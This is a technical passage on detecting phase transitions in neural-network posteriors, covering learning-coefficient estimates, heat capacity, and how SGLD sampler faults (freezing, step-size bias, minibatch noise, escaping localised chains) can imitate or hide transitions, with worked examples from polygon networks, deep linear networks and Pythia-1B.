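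These transitions concern the activity of units in a network with fixed weights, not a posterior over weights. The method would carry over directly. Sampling would start from the prior instead of the uniform start, and it could still stay in the broad phase. An informed start could use solutions from training runs, but it would favour the phases the analyst already knows.

Tulinski, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles*, sampled a posterior over weights. They predicted that as the Gaussian prior on the weights weakened, the patterns generated by a network trained on three data points would align with one direction in the data, then two, then three. The alignments they found using Langevin sampling with an accept-or-reject step closely matched these predictions. Their theory supplied the order parameters in advance, so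 they could track the transitions directly without relying on energy peaks.

### How a stuck chain hides the peak

Every quantity above is an average over draws, so a chain that stays in one phase gives estimates for that phase only. At the polygon crossing, such a chain would give a variance of about 7 or 8.5, depending on the phase, instead of 37, and a histogram with a single peak. More draws from the same phase would reduce the sampling noise in these estimates but would not correct them.

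Pooling stuck chains can produce the opposite error. In the earlier example at $n=4{,}000$, with one chain stuck in the hexagon and five in the 5⁺-gon, the pooled variance would be about 420, although the true value is about 8.5. R-hat for the energy would reveal the problem.

The covariance identity provides a further check across temperatures. The average energy must fall between two values of $\beta$ by exactly the area under the variance curve:

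$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta_1}[E]-\mathbb{E}_{\beta_2}[E]=\int_{\beta_1}^{\beta_2}\mathrm{Var}_\beta(E)\,d\beta.$$

Suppose the chains are stuck in the pentagon at $\beta=0.95$ and in the hexagon at $\beta=1.05$. The average energy then drops by about 11.6 nats between the two values of $\beta$, but the measured variances imply a drop of only 0.8 nats. If the chains mixed well, the variance would be about 37, which implies a drop of 3.7 nats, and the measured averages would differ by about that amount.

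A mismatch can also mean that a narrow peak lies between the sampled temperatures, so the analyst should add temperatures there. If the chains mix, some of the new runs will have a large variance and the two sides of the identity will agree. If the chains are stuck, the variance will stay small at every temperature and the jump will remain. The check cannot detect a phase that the chains missed at every temperature, because the energies and variances from the visited phase alone satisfy the identity.

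## Learning-coefficient estimates across sample sizes

The average energy of the draws in a phase also gives an estimate of the phase's learning coefficient. Phases usually differ in this coefficient, so a jump in the estimate as the sample size grows can suggest a transition without the use of an order parameter. With the usual settings, however, the jump appears at a much larger sample size than the transition in the ordinary posterior, and it can go in the wrong direction.

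### The estimator and its settings

Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) as

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_\beta[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $w^*$ is the solution under study and the average runs over tempered draws near it. Within one phase, the energy exceeds its minimum by $\lambda/\beta$ on average, so multiplying by $\beta$ leaves $\lambda$. (WBIC is the same average energy, taken over the whole posterior.)

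To keep the draws near $w^*$, the estimator replaces the prior with a Gaussian centred there:

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ keeps the draws closer to $w^*$. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives the SGLD step for this distribution, in which the prior contributes a pull of $\gamma(w^*-w_t)$ towards $w^*$. The chain starts at $w^*$. To get the estimate, the analyst averages the loss over the later steps, subtracts the loss at $w^*$ and multiplies the difference by $n\beta$.

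By the Gamma law, $\beta$ times the excess energy has both mean and variance $\lambda$. For the hexagon, $\lambda=8.5$, so one independent draw has a standard deviation of 2.9, and a standard error of 0.1 requires about 850 independent draws. The reference loss must also be accurate, because the estimator multiplies any error in it by $n\beta$. An error of 0.001 in the loss shifts the estimate by 0.6 at $n=5{,}000$, where $n\beta$ is 587, and by 72 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$, where $n\beta$ is about 72,000.

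The heat capacity also estimates $\lambda$ and can be computed without a reference loss, but it is much noisier. For the hexagon, it takes about 23 times as many draws to reach the same precision.

The choice of $\gamma$ also affects the result. For a quadratic loss with curvature $\mu_i$ in direction $i$, a formula in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, amounts to

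$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

A direction adds about one half to the estimated learning coefficient if its curvature is far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and almost nothing if its curvature is far below. If $\gamma$ is too large, the estimate leaves out directions that the data constrain, and if it is too small, the Gaussian term does not keep the chain near its center. Chen and colleagues used $\gamma=0.1$ for their most careful estimates in the polygon network. The hexagon nearest to a regular pentagon is about 1.8 units away in parameter space, so the Gaussian term raises its energy by only about 0.15 nats. At this setting, a chain that stays near the pentagon does so because of the shape of the loss or because the run is short.

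### Around one fixed solution

The estimator is asymptotically unbiased by a theorem of Watanabe's, which Hitchcock and Hoogland restate for the local case. If the analyst follows one solution as the dataset grows, the average estimate should therefore level off at that solution's $\lambda$, whether or not the solution's phase holds most of the posterior.

It may level off slowly. In a regular model with $d$ parameters that contains the true distribution, the average excess energy over the best-fitting parameter is $d/(2\beta)$. The true parameter fits the sample slightly worse than the best-fitting one, by $d/2$ nats on average. If the true parameter serves as $w^*$, the estimate therefore averages

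$$\frac d2\left(1-\frac{1}{\log n}\right),$$

which is 78 per cent of the correct value at $n=100$, 86 per cent at 1,000 and still only 93 per cent at a million. If the best-fitting parameter serves as $w^*$, the average is $d/2$ at every $n$. An analyst who compares sample sizes should therefore refit the solution to each dataset before sampling around it.

The curve can also rise because a larger $n\beta$ makes the estimator sensitive to finer structure. Chen and Murfet liken the inverse temperature to a resolution dial. They split the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths and prove, under certain assumptions, that the estimate is insensitive to patterns weaker than a threshold. The estimate then describes the geometry of a simplified data distribution, which may be why it can be reliable even at a solution that does not quite minimise the true loss.

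In the earlier 40-parameter example of a smooth crossover, the estimate would rise from 10 to 20 in this way, although the model has only one phase.

Many published LLC curves plot the estimate against training time, with $n$ fixed and $w^*$ moving. In the polygon network, Chen and colleagues found that the estimate jumped whenever the training loss dropped from one plateau to the next. Neubauer and Assis trained the same kind of network with 200 random seeds for each setting, and also found that solutions with lower loss tended to have higher estimates. These curves describe the solutions that training visited but don't measure their occupancies in the posterior.

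### Over the whole posterior

To detect a transition in the posterior, the average must cover all the phases, using the ordinary prior instead of the Gaussian around $w^*$. The polygon network illustrates the curve this should produce. The figures below are derived from the approximate free-energy formula, including only the pentagon and hexagon, and are not experimental results.

Because $n\beta$ takes the place of $n$ in the tempered posterior, the pentagon and hexagon have equal weight when

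$$\frac{n}{\log n}\approx601,$$

which gives $n\approx5{,}130$, compared with 601 in the ordinary posterior. With 601 data points and $\beta=1/\log n$, the hexagon's share is only about 0.05 per cent. An analyst who looked for a jump in the estimate between 500 and 800 data points would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the posterior had no transition there.

The height of the curve depends on the reference loss. If the analyst uses the loss of the best solution, the hexagon, then every pentagon draw also carries the difference in loss between the two solutions, multiplied by $n\beta$:

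$$\hat\lambda_{\text{all}}\approx\pi_5\,(7+0.02055\,n\beta)+\pi_6\cdot8.5.$$

Here $\pi_5$ and $\pi_6$ are the shares of the pentagon and hexagon at that value of $n\beta$. The analyst can instead label each draw by phase and subtract the loss of that phase's solution, which gives the estimate $7\pi_5+8.5\pi_6$. The table shows both versions and the heat capacity.

| $n$ | $n\beta$ | Hexagon's share | Estimate, hexagon's loss | Estimate, own phase's loss | Heat capacity |
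|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 145 | 0.07% | 10.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2,000 | 263 | 0.3% | 12.4 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 3,000 | 375 | 2% | 14.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| 4,000 | 482 | 11% | 16.0 | 7.2 | 14 |
| 5,130 | 601 | 50% | 13.9 | 7.7 | 37 |
| 6,000 | 690 | 83% | 10.6 | 8.2 | 31 |
| 7,000 | 791 | 97% | 8.9 | 8.5 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1,086 | 99.99% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

With the hexagon's loss as the reference, the estimate starts near 7 and would reach about 19 at the crossing if all the draws were still pentagons. Hexagon draws start to lower the estimate before the crossing, so it peaks at about 16, near $n=4{,}100$, and then falls to 8.5. No phase has a coefficient of 16, and the estimate falls even though the true coefficient rises by 1.5.

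In a larger model the false signal would be much stronger. For the earlier pair of phases whose learning coefficients differ by 50, the estimate would fall by about 257 as the posterior moved to the phase with the higher coefficient.

When each phase's own loss is used as the reference, the estimate steps from 7 to 8.5, as expected. But this version requires an order parameter to label the draws by phase, and those labels already give the occupancies. It is mainly useful for checking that each phase has roughly the coefficient the theory predicts for its solution.

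The step is also very gradual, with the hexagon's share rising from 10 to 90 per cent between about 3,950 and 6,310 data points. That range is almost 2,400 data points, compared with 240 in the ordinary posterior. Chance variation between datasets would move the crossing by about 760 data points either way if the posterior contained only one kind of pentagon. This is 15 per cent of the sample size at the crossing, compared with about 38 per cent at $\beta=1$, because tempering a large dataset averages out more of the chance variation than drawing a small one does.

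The heat capacity gives a useful check on the first version of the curve. By the covariance identity,

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda_{\text{all}}}{d\log(n\beta)}=\hat\lambda_{\text{all}}-C,$$

where $C$ is the heat capacity. The curve is flat only where the two are equal. At $n=3{,}000$ the estimate is nearly twice the heat capacity, which shows that it is not the coefficient of a single phase. At the peak the two agree, at about 16, so the check can pass by coincidence at one sample size. An analyst should compare them at several.

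### Plotting against $n\beta$

The estimator can use $\beta=\beta_0/\log n$ with constants $\beta_0$ other than 1. Chen and Murfet point out that Watanabe's theorem covers these temperatures and that SGLD often behaves better at them. But the choice of $\beta_0$ changes the sample size at which a transition appears. The polygon crossing would be at about 2,330 data points with $\beta_0=2$ and at about 11,200 with $\beta_0=0.5$. Curves that use different constants can therefore seem to disagree about a transition when they agree.

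Plotting the estimate against $n\beta$ removes this difference, because the crossing is then at about 601 in every case. Analysts can also compare the plot directly with occupancies measured at $\beta=1$. The scale of the likelihood still has to match, because halving the squared error doubles the value of $n\beta$ at the crossing.

### Equal coefficients in different phases

The 5⁺-gon and the hexagon differ in structure and loss, but both have a learning coefficient of 8.5. The coefficient is a total over all directions, so very different solutions can have the same value. According to the free-energy formula, the hexagon becomes more probable than the 5⁺-gon at about $n\beta=200$. If the posterior contained only these two phases, an estimate that used each phase's own loss would stay at 8.5 throughout the change.

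The loss would distinguish these two phases, but not two solutions that fit equally well and have equal learning coefficients. Detecting a change between those would require an order parameter based on the solutions' structure.

A jump in the estimate is also weak evidence of a transition unless other measurements support it. It could come from a chain that left its phase, a different reference solution, or finer resolution at a larger $n\beta$. In a real transition of the posterior, the average loss, the order parameter and the estimate should all change over the same range of $n\beta$. The changes should also have the expected sizes. In the polygon network, the minimum loss should fall by 0.0206 and the number of hull vertices should go from five to six. If the estimate jumps while the loss and the number of vertices stay the same, the jump probably reflects a problem with the sampler.

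### How accurate are the polygon estimates?

Chen and colleagues knew the exact learning coefficients of three solutions, so they could check the estimator against them. They used $n=5{,}000$, $\gamma=0.1$ and ten chains of 10,000 steps for each solution.

| Solution | Exact $\lambda$ | Estimate | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
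| 6-gon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are 6 to 17 per cent too high. One possible reason is the rule for rejecting chains. Chen and colleagues discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the draws had a lower loss than the solution. This removes chains that have moved to a better phase, but it also tends to remove chains with low losses for other reasons, which raises the average.

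The difference between the pentagon and hexagon estimates is more accurate than either estimate. It is 1.3, and the exact difference is 1.5. This fits Neubauer and Assis's warning that absolute values depend heavily on the sampler's settings and that only relative changes within one data distribution are meaningful. But the errors do not always cancel. The estimates for the 5⁺-gon and the hexagon differ by 0.9, although their exact coefficients are equal.

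Errors of this size matter when predicting a transition from the estimates, because the free-energy formula multiplies them by $\log n$. Near the polygon crossing, an error of 0.1 in $\Delta\lambda$ changes the log-odds by 0.64 nats and moves the predicted crossing by about 35 data points. Replacing the exact coefficients with the estimates moves the predicted crossing from 601 to 539. To locate the crossing within 10 data points, an analyst would need to know $\Delta\lambda$ to within 0.03, even if the rest of the formula were exact. Thermodynamic integration avoids this problem because it measures the whole free-energy difference, including the constant.

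### Negative estimates

An estimate of the learning coefficient is negative whenever the draws have a lower average loss than $w^*$, even though the true coefficient cannot be negative. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at several high-loss solutions that training passed through, and traced them to chains that had moved into a phase with lower loss.

For example, a square with one positive bias has a loss of 0.104. If a chain starts there with $n=5{,}000$ and soon drops to the pentagon, the estimate will be about

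$$587\times(0.0687-0.1042)+7\approx-14.$$

A partial escape is harder to notice because the estimate can remain positive and plausible. Chen and colleagues estimated this square's coefficient at 5.8. If a fifth of the draws came from the pentagon, the estimate would be about 1.9. Analysts should therefore inspect the loss along every chain, even when the estimate looks reasonable.

Smaller steps reduced the problem but needed longer runs. Chen and colleagues had used one step size for each whole training run because they could not predict which solutions the run would visit. For their later estimates they chose step sizes by hand, from $5\times10^{-7}$ for some of the squares to $5\times10^{-5}$ for the pentagons and the hexagon. A single step size may also fail in a sweep over sample size, because a larger $n\beta$ makes the energy surface steeper. The step-size error can then change with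 $n$ and add a false trend to the estimates.

### Deep linear networks with known coefficients

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a larger benchmark from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices. These networks are highly singular because many combinations of matrices have the same product. Recent mathematical results give the exact learning coefficient at chosen solutions, so they could test samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters.

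Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain SGLD with four other stochastic-gradient samplers on 100 randomly generated problems. The benchmark used a million data points, $\beta=1/\log n$, $\gamma=1$ and batches of 500. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps, of which the first 90 per cent were burn-in. Every sampler had a mean error near zero at some step size, but a substantial fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its mean error was near zero.

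Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of settings. They also ranked solutions by their coefficients more reliably, especially in the larger networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the one based on RMSProp, an optimisation method that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. When its step size is too large, its estimates become absurdly high or the calculation fails, whereas plain SGLD can give a plausible wrong answer. The RMSProp variant also gave more consistent estimates over training in a small language model, where the exact coefficients are unknown.

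The direction of the error depended on how singular the solution was. In networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the learning coefficient at the most singular ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical solutions. This is a problem for detecting transitions because the sampler's bias would change if the posterior moved from a very singular phase to a less singular one, and the measured step could then be larger or smaller than the real one.

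The benchmark is good evidence that local sampling can recover a learning coefficient in a very large model. It is weaker evidence about other networks, since deep linear networks do not include every kind of singularity. Theory does not establish that the method works on those networks either, because Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded neighbourhood of the solution, whereas the Gaussian term lets chains move any distance from it. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem.

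### Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested the estimator on Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters and 154 saved training checkpoints. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They ran SGLD on the whole model and on five of its components at each of four checkpoints, which gave 24 cases.

The chains used the reference software's settings, with $\gamma=100$ and $n\beta=636$, which is $n/\log n$ for the 5,475 predictions scored. After 160 steps, the typical weight had moved by about three times the root-mean-square size of the weights in its matrix, or about seven times with a larger step size. Every chain had left the region in which the model's predictions stay nearly the same. The learning-coefficient estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases at every setting. Their median was −172 at the smaller step size, and raising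 $n\beta$ to 1,700 lowered it to −544.

These negative values have a different cause from those in the polygon network. Random noise accounted for most of the sampler's movement, but the gradient also fitted the model to the small set of bracket strings. With the smaller step size, sampling from the last checkpoint lowered the full model's loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 0.81. The estimator's main assumption, that the checkpoint is a minimum of this loss, was false because Pythia-1B was trained on general text.

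Stronger localisation did not solve the problem. Holding the weights within about 5 per cent of their typical size required a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. At that strength the loss gradient had almost no influence, so the draws came from the Gaussian prior around the checkpoint. An estimate from such draws measures the average curvature of the loss near the checkpoint, whereas the learning coefficient describes how the loss limits the draws.

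Ji and colleagues ran short chains and used only plain SGLD in this test, so longer runs with an adaptive sampler might do better. Their results still show that standard settings can fail badly in a large pretrained model, and that small weight movement doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues replaced the loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum. They perturbed one component at a time and kept only draws that left the predictions nearly unchanged. They also estimated the spread of curvatures in all 144 components, so they could calculate the quadratic estimate at any temperature without sampling.

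This estimate kept growing as $n\beta/\gamma$ increased. It grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase between $10^4$ and $10^6$, and faster beyond that range. The curvatures had no gap separating directions the data constrain from those they don't, so the count included more and more directions.

A sweep over sample size would have the same problem. If $n$ went from 100,000 to a million with $\gamma$ fixed, $n\beta$ would grow by a factor of 8.3, and at the measured rate the estimate would rise by about 3.6 even if the solution stayed the same. Raising $\gamma$ in proportion to $n\beta$ would keep the quadratic estimate constant for a fixed solution. Any remaining change in the estimate would then be better evidence that the solution had changed, although the estimate would no longer approach the learning coefficient as $n$ grew.

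## Sampler faults that look like transitions

A sampler can produce a jump in occupancy, energy or the learning-coefficient estimate at a sample size where the posterior hardly changes. At least five faults can cause this, and each depends on a choice the analyst makes, such as the run length, the step size or the rule for labelling draws. Changing that choice moves a false transition but not a real one.

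### Freezing as the data grow

The time to cross a loss barrier grows exponentially with the sample size. Suppose it averages $t_0e^{n\delta}$ steps. A run of $T$ steps then stops crossing at about

$$n_{\text{freeze}}=\frac{1}{\delta}\log\frac{T}{t_0}.$$

With $t_0=10$, $\delta=0.01$ and $T=5{,}000$, this is about 620. If phase B holds 90 per cent of the posterior at every size from 400 to 1,000, and all the chains start in phase A, the draws will be mostly from B at 400 and almost entirely from A at 1,000. The plot will therefore show a transition from B to A that does not occur in the posterior.

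The false switch is also gradual enough to be mistaken for a real one. The chance that a chain crosses at least once falls from 90 to 10 per cent over about 310 data points, while the real switch in the polygon network takes about 240.

The test is to run the chains for longer. Running them ten times as long moves the freezing point by $\log(10)/\delta$, from about 620 to about 850, but does not move a true critical sample size. The test is weak when the barrier is steep. With $\delta=0.1$, the freezing point moves by only 23 data points, which an analyst could easily mistake for no movement.

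A longer run can also reveal a change that a shorter one misses. In the deep networks of Baglioni and colleagues, averages taken in the metastable state continued the smooth trend from shallower networks and agreed with the paper's theory. Only averages taken after the sampler left that state showed the sudden drop in loss at six layers. NUTS left within a few hundred iterations, but some samplers took millions of updates, so whether a plot of loss against depth showed a jump depended on the sampler and the length of the run.

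### Steps that are too long

The error from finite steps can be worked out exactly for a quadratic loss, $L=\tfrac12hw^2$. Let $k=n\beta h$, and leave out the prior. With exact gradients, the Langevin update becomes

$$w_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{\epsilon k}{2}\right)w_t+\sqrt\epsilon\,\xi_t.$$

In the long run the variance $V$ must be the same before and after a step, so $V=(1-\epsilon k/2)^2V+\epsilon$. Solving for $V$ gives

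$$V=\frac{1}{k\,(1-\epsilon k/4)}.$$

The correct variance is $1/k$. The chain's variance is always larger, and it becomes infinite at

$$n=\frac{4}{\epsilon\beta h}.$$

A sweep over $n$ with a fixed step size therefore ends in a sudden jump. The table shows what happens as $n$ approaches the limit, which is 1,000 data points for $h=1$, $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.004$. The correct average energy above the minimum is 0.5 nats at every $n$.

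| $n$ | Correct variance | Chain's variance | Chain's energy above the minimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0111 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 1.0 |
| 800 | 0.0013 | 0.0063 | 2.5 |
| 900 | 0.0011 | 0.0111 | 5.0 |
| 990 | 0.0010 | 0.1010 | 50 |

In a model with several phases, the chain may leave the steep valley and settle in a flatter phase, where $\epsilon k$ is still below 4, instead of running off to infinity. The draws then show a switch from a steep phase to a flat one as $n$ grows, the reverse of the usual transition.

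Parameter averages won't reveal the problem. *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) shows for a Gaussian example that the chain's mean is correct at any step size, even though its variance is too large. R-hat won't reveal it either, because chains with the same step size converge to the same wrong distribution.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of the step-size bias in learning-coefficient estimates as an open problem. For a quadratic loss, the bias can be calculated. A direction with $k_i=n\beta h_i$ contributes $\tfrac12/(1-\epsilon k_i/4)$ to the estimate instead of $\tfrac12$, so the estimate rises with $n$ even if the solution never changes.

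Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that Langevin sampling without an accept-or-reject step diverges at any step size if the gradient grows faster than linearly. This applies to deep linear networks, whose loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ for $N$ layers. With a quartic energy $Kw^4/4$, for example, and ignoring the noise, every step that starts beyond $|w|=2/\sqrt{\epsilon K}$ overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. The chain can remain stable until a rare fluctuation takes it past that point. A longer run is more likely to include such a fluctuation, so divergence tends to appear at a smaller $n$, whereas the freezing point moves to a larger $n$.

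Halving the step size is the simplest test. It doubles the sample size at which the sampler becomes unstable in a quadratic valley but does not move a real crossing. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) runs a more thorough version, plotting the learning-coefficient estimate against the step size for a few training runs and checkpoints to find a plateau where the estimate does not depend on the step size. In a sweep over $n$, the plateau must include the chosen step size at the largest $n$, where the energy is steepest.

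Another check uses the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which adds an accept-or-reject test to each Langevin step. Lau and colleagues computed the probability that this test would have accepted each step of their SGLD chains. They had tuned the step size only once for each size class of deep linear network, and the average acceptance probability varied widely between networks. They suggest a low average may indicate a poor estimate.

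Running MALA is a stronger check but takes more computation. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared it with SGLD at sample sizes from 100 to 100,000, using a step size of $10^{-5}$ for both, and the estimates agreed. The agreement is reassuring only for small steps. At the largest sample size, the formula above puts the limit at a curvature of about 46, so the steps were small unless the loss was very sharply curved.

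*Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) proves that shrinking the step size during the run removes the bias, under conditions on how fast the gradient grows. But the error then falls slowly, at best as the inverse cube root of the number of steps, so ten times the accuracy takes a thousand times as many steps. An unbiased sampler with a constant step size would need only a hundred times as many.

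### Minibatch noise as a hidden temperature

SGLD estimates the gradient from a batch of $m$ data points. If the gradient on a single data point has standard deviation $s$, the batch adds noise with variance $\epsilon^2n^2\beta^2s^2/(4m)$ to each step, on top of the deliberate noise with variance $\epsilon$. When the steps are small, the effect is to multiply the temperature by

$$R=1+\frac{\epsilon\,n^2\beta^2s^2}{4m}.$$

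The chain then samples at an effective value of $n\beta/R$ instead of $n\beta$. Because $R$ grows as $n^2$, this effective value rises at first and then falls.

With $\epsilon=5\times10^{-5}$, $m=50$, $s=1$ and $\beta=1$, the effective sample size peaks at 1,000, when the true sample size is 2,000. The transition predicted at 601 data points for the polygon network therefore appears at about 670. At about 6,000 data points, the effective sample size has fallen back to 601 and the chain switches back to the first phase, though the posterior does not.

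Many analysts make the step size inversely proportional to $n$, which prevents the reversal but caps the effective sample size. With $\epsilon=0.2/n$ and the other settings as before, the effective sample size is $n/(1+n/1{,}000)$, which never exceeds 1,000, and the transition at $n=601$ appears at about $n=1{,}500$. With batches of 25, the cap is 500, so the transition never appears.

Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved that such a ceiling exists for losses with a single bowl-shaped minimum. As the dataset grows, the posterior keeps narrowing, but the SGLD draws stay spread out and come to resemble those of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. In their two-parameter logistic regression on 100 to 100,000 data points, the distance between the chain's mean and the best parameter shrank in proportion to $1/n$ with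 full gradients but levelled off with SGLD.

In a model with several phases, gradient noise may not act like a single temperature, because it depends on how much the gradient varies between data points, which can differ between phases and between directions. For example, a phase that fits every data point exactly has no gradient noise at its solution. The share of samples in each phase may therefore match no tempered posterior, in which case correcting the temperature afterwards would not recover the right shares.

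If the crossing moves when the batch size changes and $n$ and $\epsilon$ stay fixed, batch noise affects it. A full-batch run also separates batch noise from step-size error, because it removes only the batch noise.

Brosse and colleagues also analysed an existing remedy called a control variate. The sampler computes the full gradient once at a reference solution, then uses batches only to estimate how the gradient elsewhere differs from that one. In their experiments, the variance of the gradient grew as $n$ instead of $n^2$. However, the noise is low only near the reference solution. If a chain crosses into another phase, its gradient estimates become much noisier, which could bias the occupancies.

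They also suggest shrinking the steps faster than $1/n$, enlarging the batches, or both, with exponents that add up to 2. By the formula above, this keeps $R$ constant as $n$ grows. The effective sample size then has no upper limit, but the crossing is still displaced by a factor of $R$.

### A localised chain that escapes

When a chain estimates a local learning coefficient, the Gaussian term $\tfrac\gamma2\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$ is meant to keep it near its solution. For a fixed $\gamma$, the pull of a better phase grows with $n$ while the Gaussian term stays the same. The localised distribution therefore has a transition of its own. If the better phase is a distance $r$ away, its critical value of $n\beta$ solves roughly

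$$n\beta\,\Delta L+\Delta\lambda\log(n\beta)+\frac{\gamma r^2}{2}=0.$$

For a chain centred on the pentagon in the polygon network, the formula gives about 530 at $\gamma=1$ and 1,250 at $\gamma=10$, ignoring the other constants. The ordinary posterior contains no $\gamma$, so a jump that moves when $\gamma$ changes does not mark a transition in that posterior. The chain may also escape later than the formula predicts, or never, because it still has to cross the barrier.

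An analyst can check for escape by running gradient descent from the last few draws. If the descent ends at a different kind of solution from the one at the centre, the chain has probably left its phase. Unlike a plot of the loss, this check works even when the two phases fit the data equally well.

A localised chain can start to fail its diagnostics almost as soon as the data begin to influence its draws, as an experiment on the language model Pythia-1B shows. Ji and colleagues sampled single components of the model at a range of inverse temperatures and compared each learning-coefficient estimate with the value a purely quadratic loss would give. At inverse temperatures up to $10^4$, the chains kept close to the checkpoint passed the diagnostics, but their draws still came almost entirely from the localising Gaussian term. From $10^5$ upwards, the gap between the two values shrank towards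 zero, as it should if the data had begun to confine the draws. The same chains failed the R-hat and effective-sample-size checks, so Ji and colleagues treat the change as indicated but not resolved.

Allowing the draws to spread further raised the estimates for the feed-forward layers to between 30 and 60 per cent above the quadratic value, but the chains had left the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. From the estimates alone, this would have looked like richer structure at larger distances.

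### Labels that become more accurate with more data

Even perfect draws can show a false trend if the rule that assigns them to phases makes fewer mistakes at larger $n$. In the polygon network, the 5⁺-gon has a small positive bias, and the sign of that bias identifies it more reliably as $n$ grows. If the posterior contained only 5⁺-gons at every sample size, counting draws with a positive bias would put their share at about 80 per cent with 50 data points, 95 per cent with 200 and 99 per cent with 400. The remaining draws would be mistaken for ordinary pentagons, which would seem to disappear gradually.

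The analyst can move the threshold as a test, without taking new draws. If the crossing moves with it, too many draws lie near the boundary. The analyst can also run gradient descent from each draw and label the endpoint. This removes most of the random scatter, though a draw near the edge of a basin can still end up in the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues did something similar for another purpose. They took 400 draws from the polygon network's posterior at $n=100$, where their labels are least certain, and trained a network starting from each. The losses during training mostly matched those of catalogued solutions, which suggests that the catalogue is reasonably complete. But one run could pass through several of these solutions, so an analyst would have to decide in advance which one to use for the label.

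### Starting in every phase and sweeping both ways

The strongest general test for freezing is to start chains in each known phase and compare the results. In a sweep over $n$, one set of chains starts in phase A at small $n$ and carries its last state forward to each larger $n$. Another set starts in phase B at large $n$ and works down in the same way. If the chains mix, both sets give the same occupancy at every $n$. Otherwise, the results depend on the direction of the sweep, which is called hysteresis.

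Both sweeps should use the same dataset, with $\beta$ varied or points added and removed, because chance differences between datasets could imitate hysteresis.

Suppose, for example, that phases A and B have equal weight at $n=1{,}000$, and that the log-odds of B over A rise by 0.01 nats per data point. Leaving A takes $10e^{0.01n}$ steps on average. The flows between the phases must balance, so leaving B takes $10e^{0.02n-10}$ steps. With 5,000 steps at each size, the upward chains are stuck in A from about $n=620$ onwards, and they never leave because the barrier keeps growing with $n$. The downward chains stay in B until about $n=810$ and then move to A. Above 810, the estimated share of A is therefore 100 per cent from the upward chains and zero from the downward chains.

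The disagreement still gives a lower limit on the critical size. Above the critical size, a chain that can leave B can also return, and it spends most of its time in B. A lasting move to A therefore shows that the critical size is larger than the size at which the move happens, here about 810. Runs ten times as long raise this limit to about 930. The upward chains never switch, so they give no upper limit. If the obstacle is a narrow entrance instead of a barrier, a steeper energy surface may eventually draw them in, and then the two sweeps bracket the transition.

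Ordinary training shows the same effect. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gradually increased the penalty on large weights in a two-layer network. Runs that started from the previous run's weights kept the accurate solution up to a higher penalty than runs that started afresh. Near the transition, runs could end either in the accurate solution or with all weights at zero. These are optimisation runs, so they show that two solutions coexist but not how much posterior probability each one has.

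Testing for hysteresis would also help interpret disagreements with theory. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) predicts that a small attention model jumps from averaging its inputs to copying one of them at around 300 training examples. SGLD draws followed the theory except near the crossover. The paper attributes the difference to large fluctuations that carry the network away from the two quantities the theory tracks. Slow mixing could produce a similar mismatch, and starting chains in both solutions could distinguish the two explanations.

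Step-size error and minibatch noise do not cause hysteresis by themselves. A chain can mix perfectly within the wrong distribution, in which case chains from every starting point give the same wrong crossing.

### Teacher–student networks with a known solution

In a teacher–student experiment, one network (the teacher) generates the data and another of the same design (the student) learns from them. The analyst knows the teacher's weights, so can start chains near them as well as at random. For some of these networks, the replica method also gives the free energies of the competing solutions in the limit of large size. The method is usually accurate but often unproved.

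*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) compared such a theory with Langevin sampling of networks with 500 inputs and 10 hidden units. The order parameter was the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's. In the specialised phase, each student unit lines up with one teacher unit. In the symmetric phase, each student unit resembles all the teacher units equally.

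For one activation function, the theory predicted an abrupt transition as the number of examples per weight increased. Chains started near the teacher followed the specialised solution as soon as it existed, before it had the lower free energy. Chains started at random reached it only beyond the predicted transition. The prediction therefore lay between the points where the two sets of runs first reached the specialised solution, and matching each run to a theoretical solution showed which states were metastable. The free energies had to come from the theory, because runs that never move between states can't show which state has more posterior probability.

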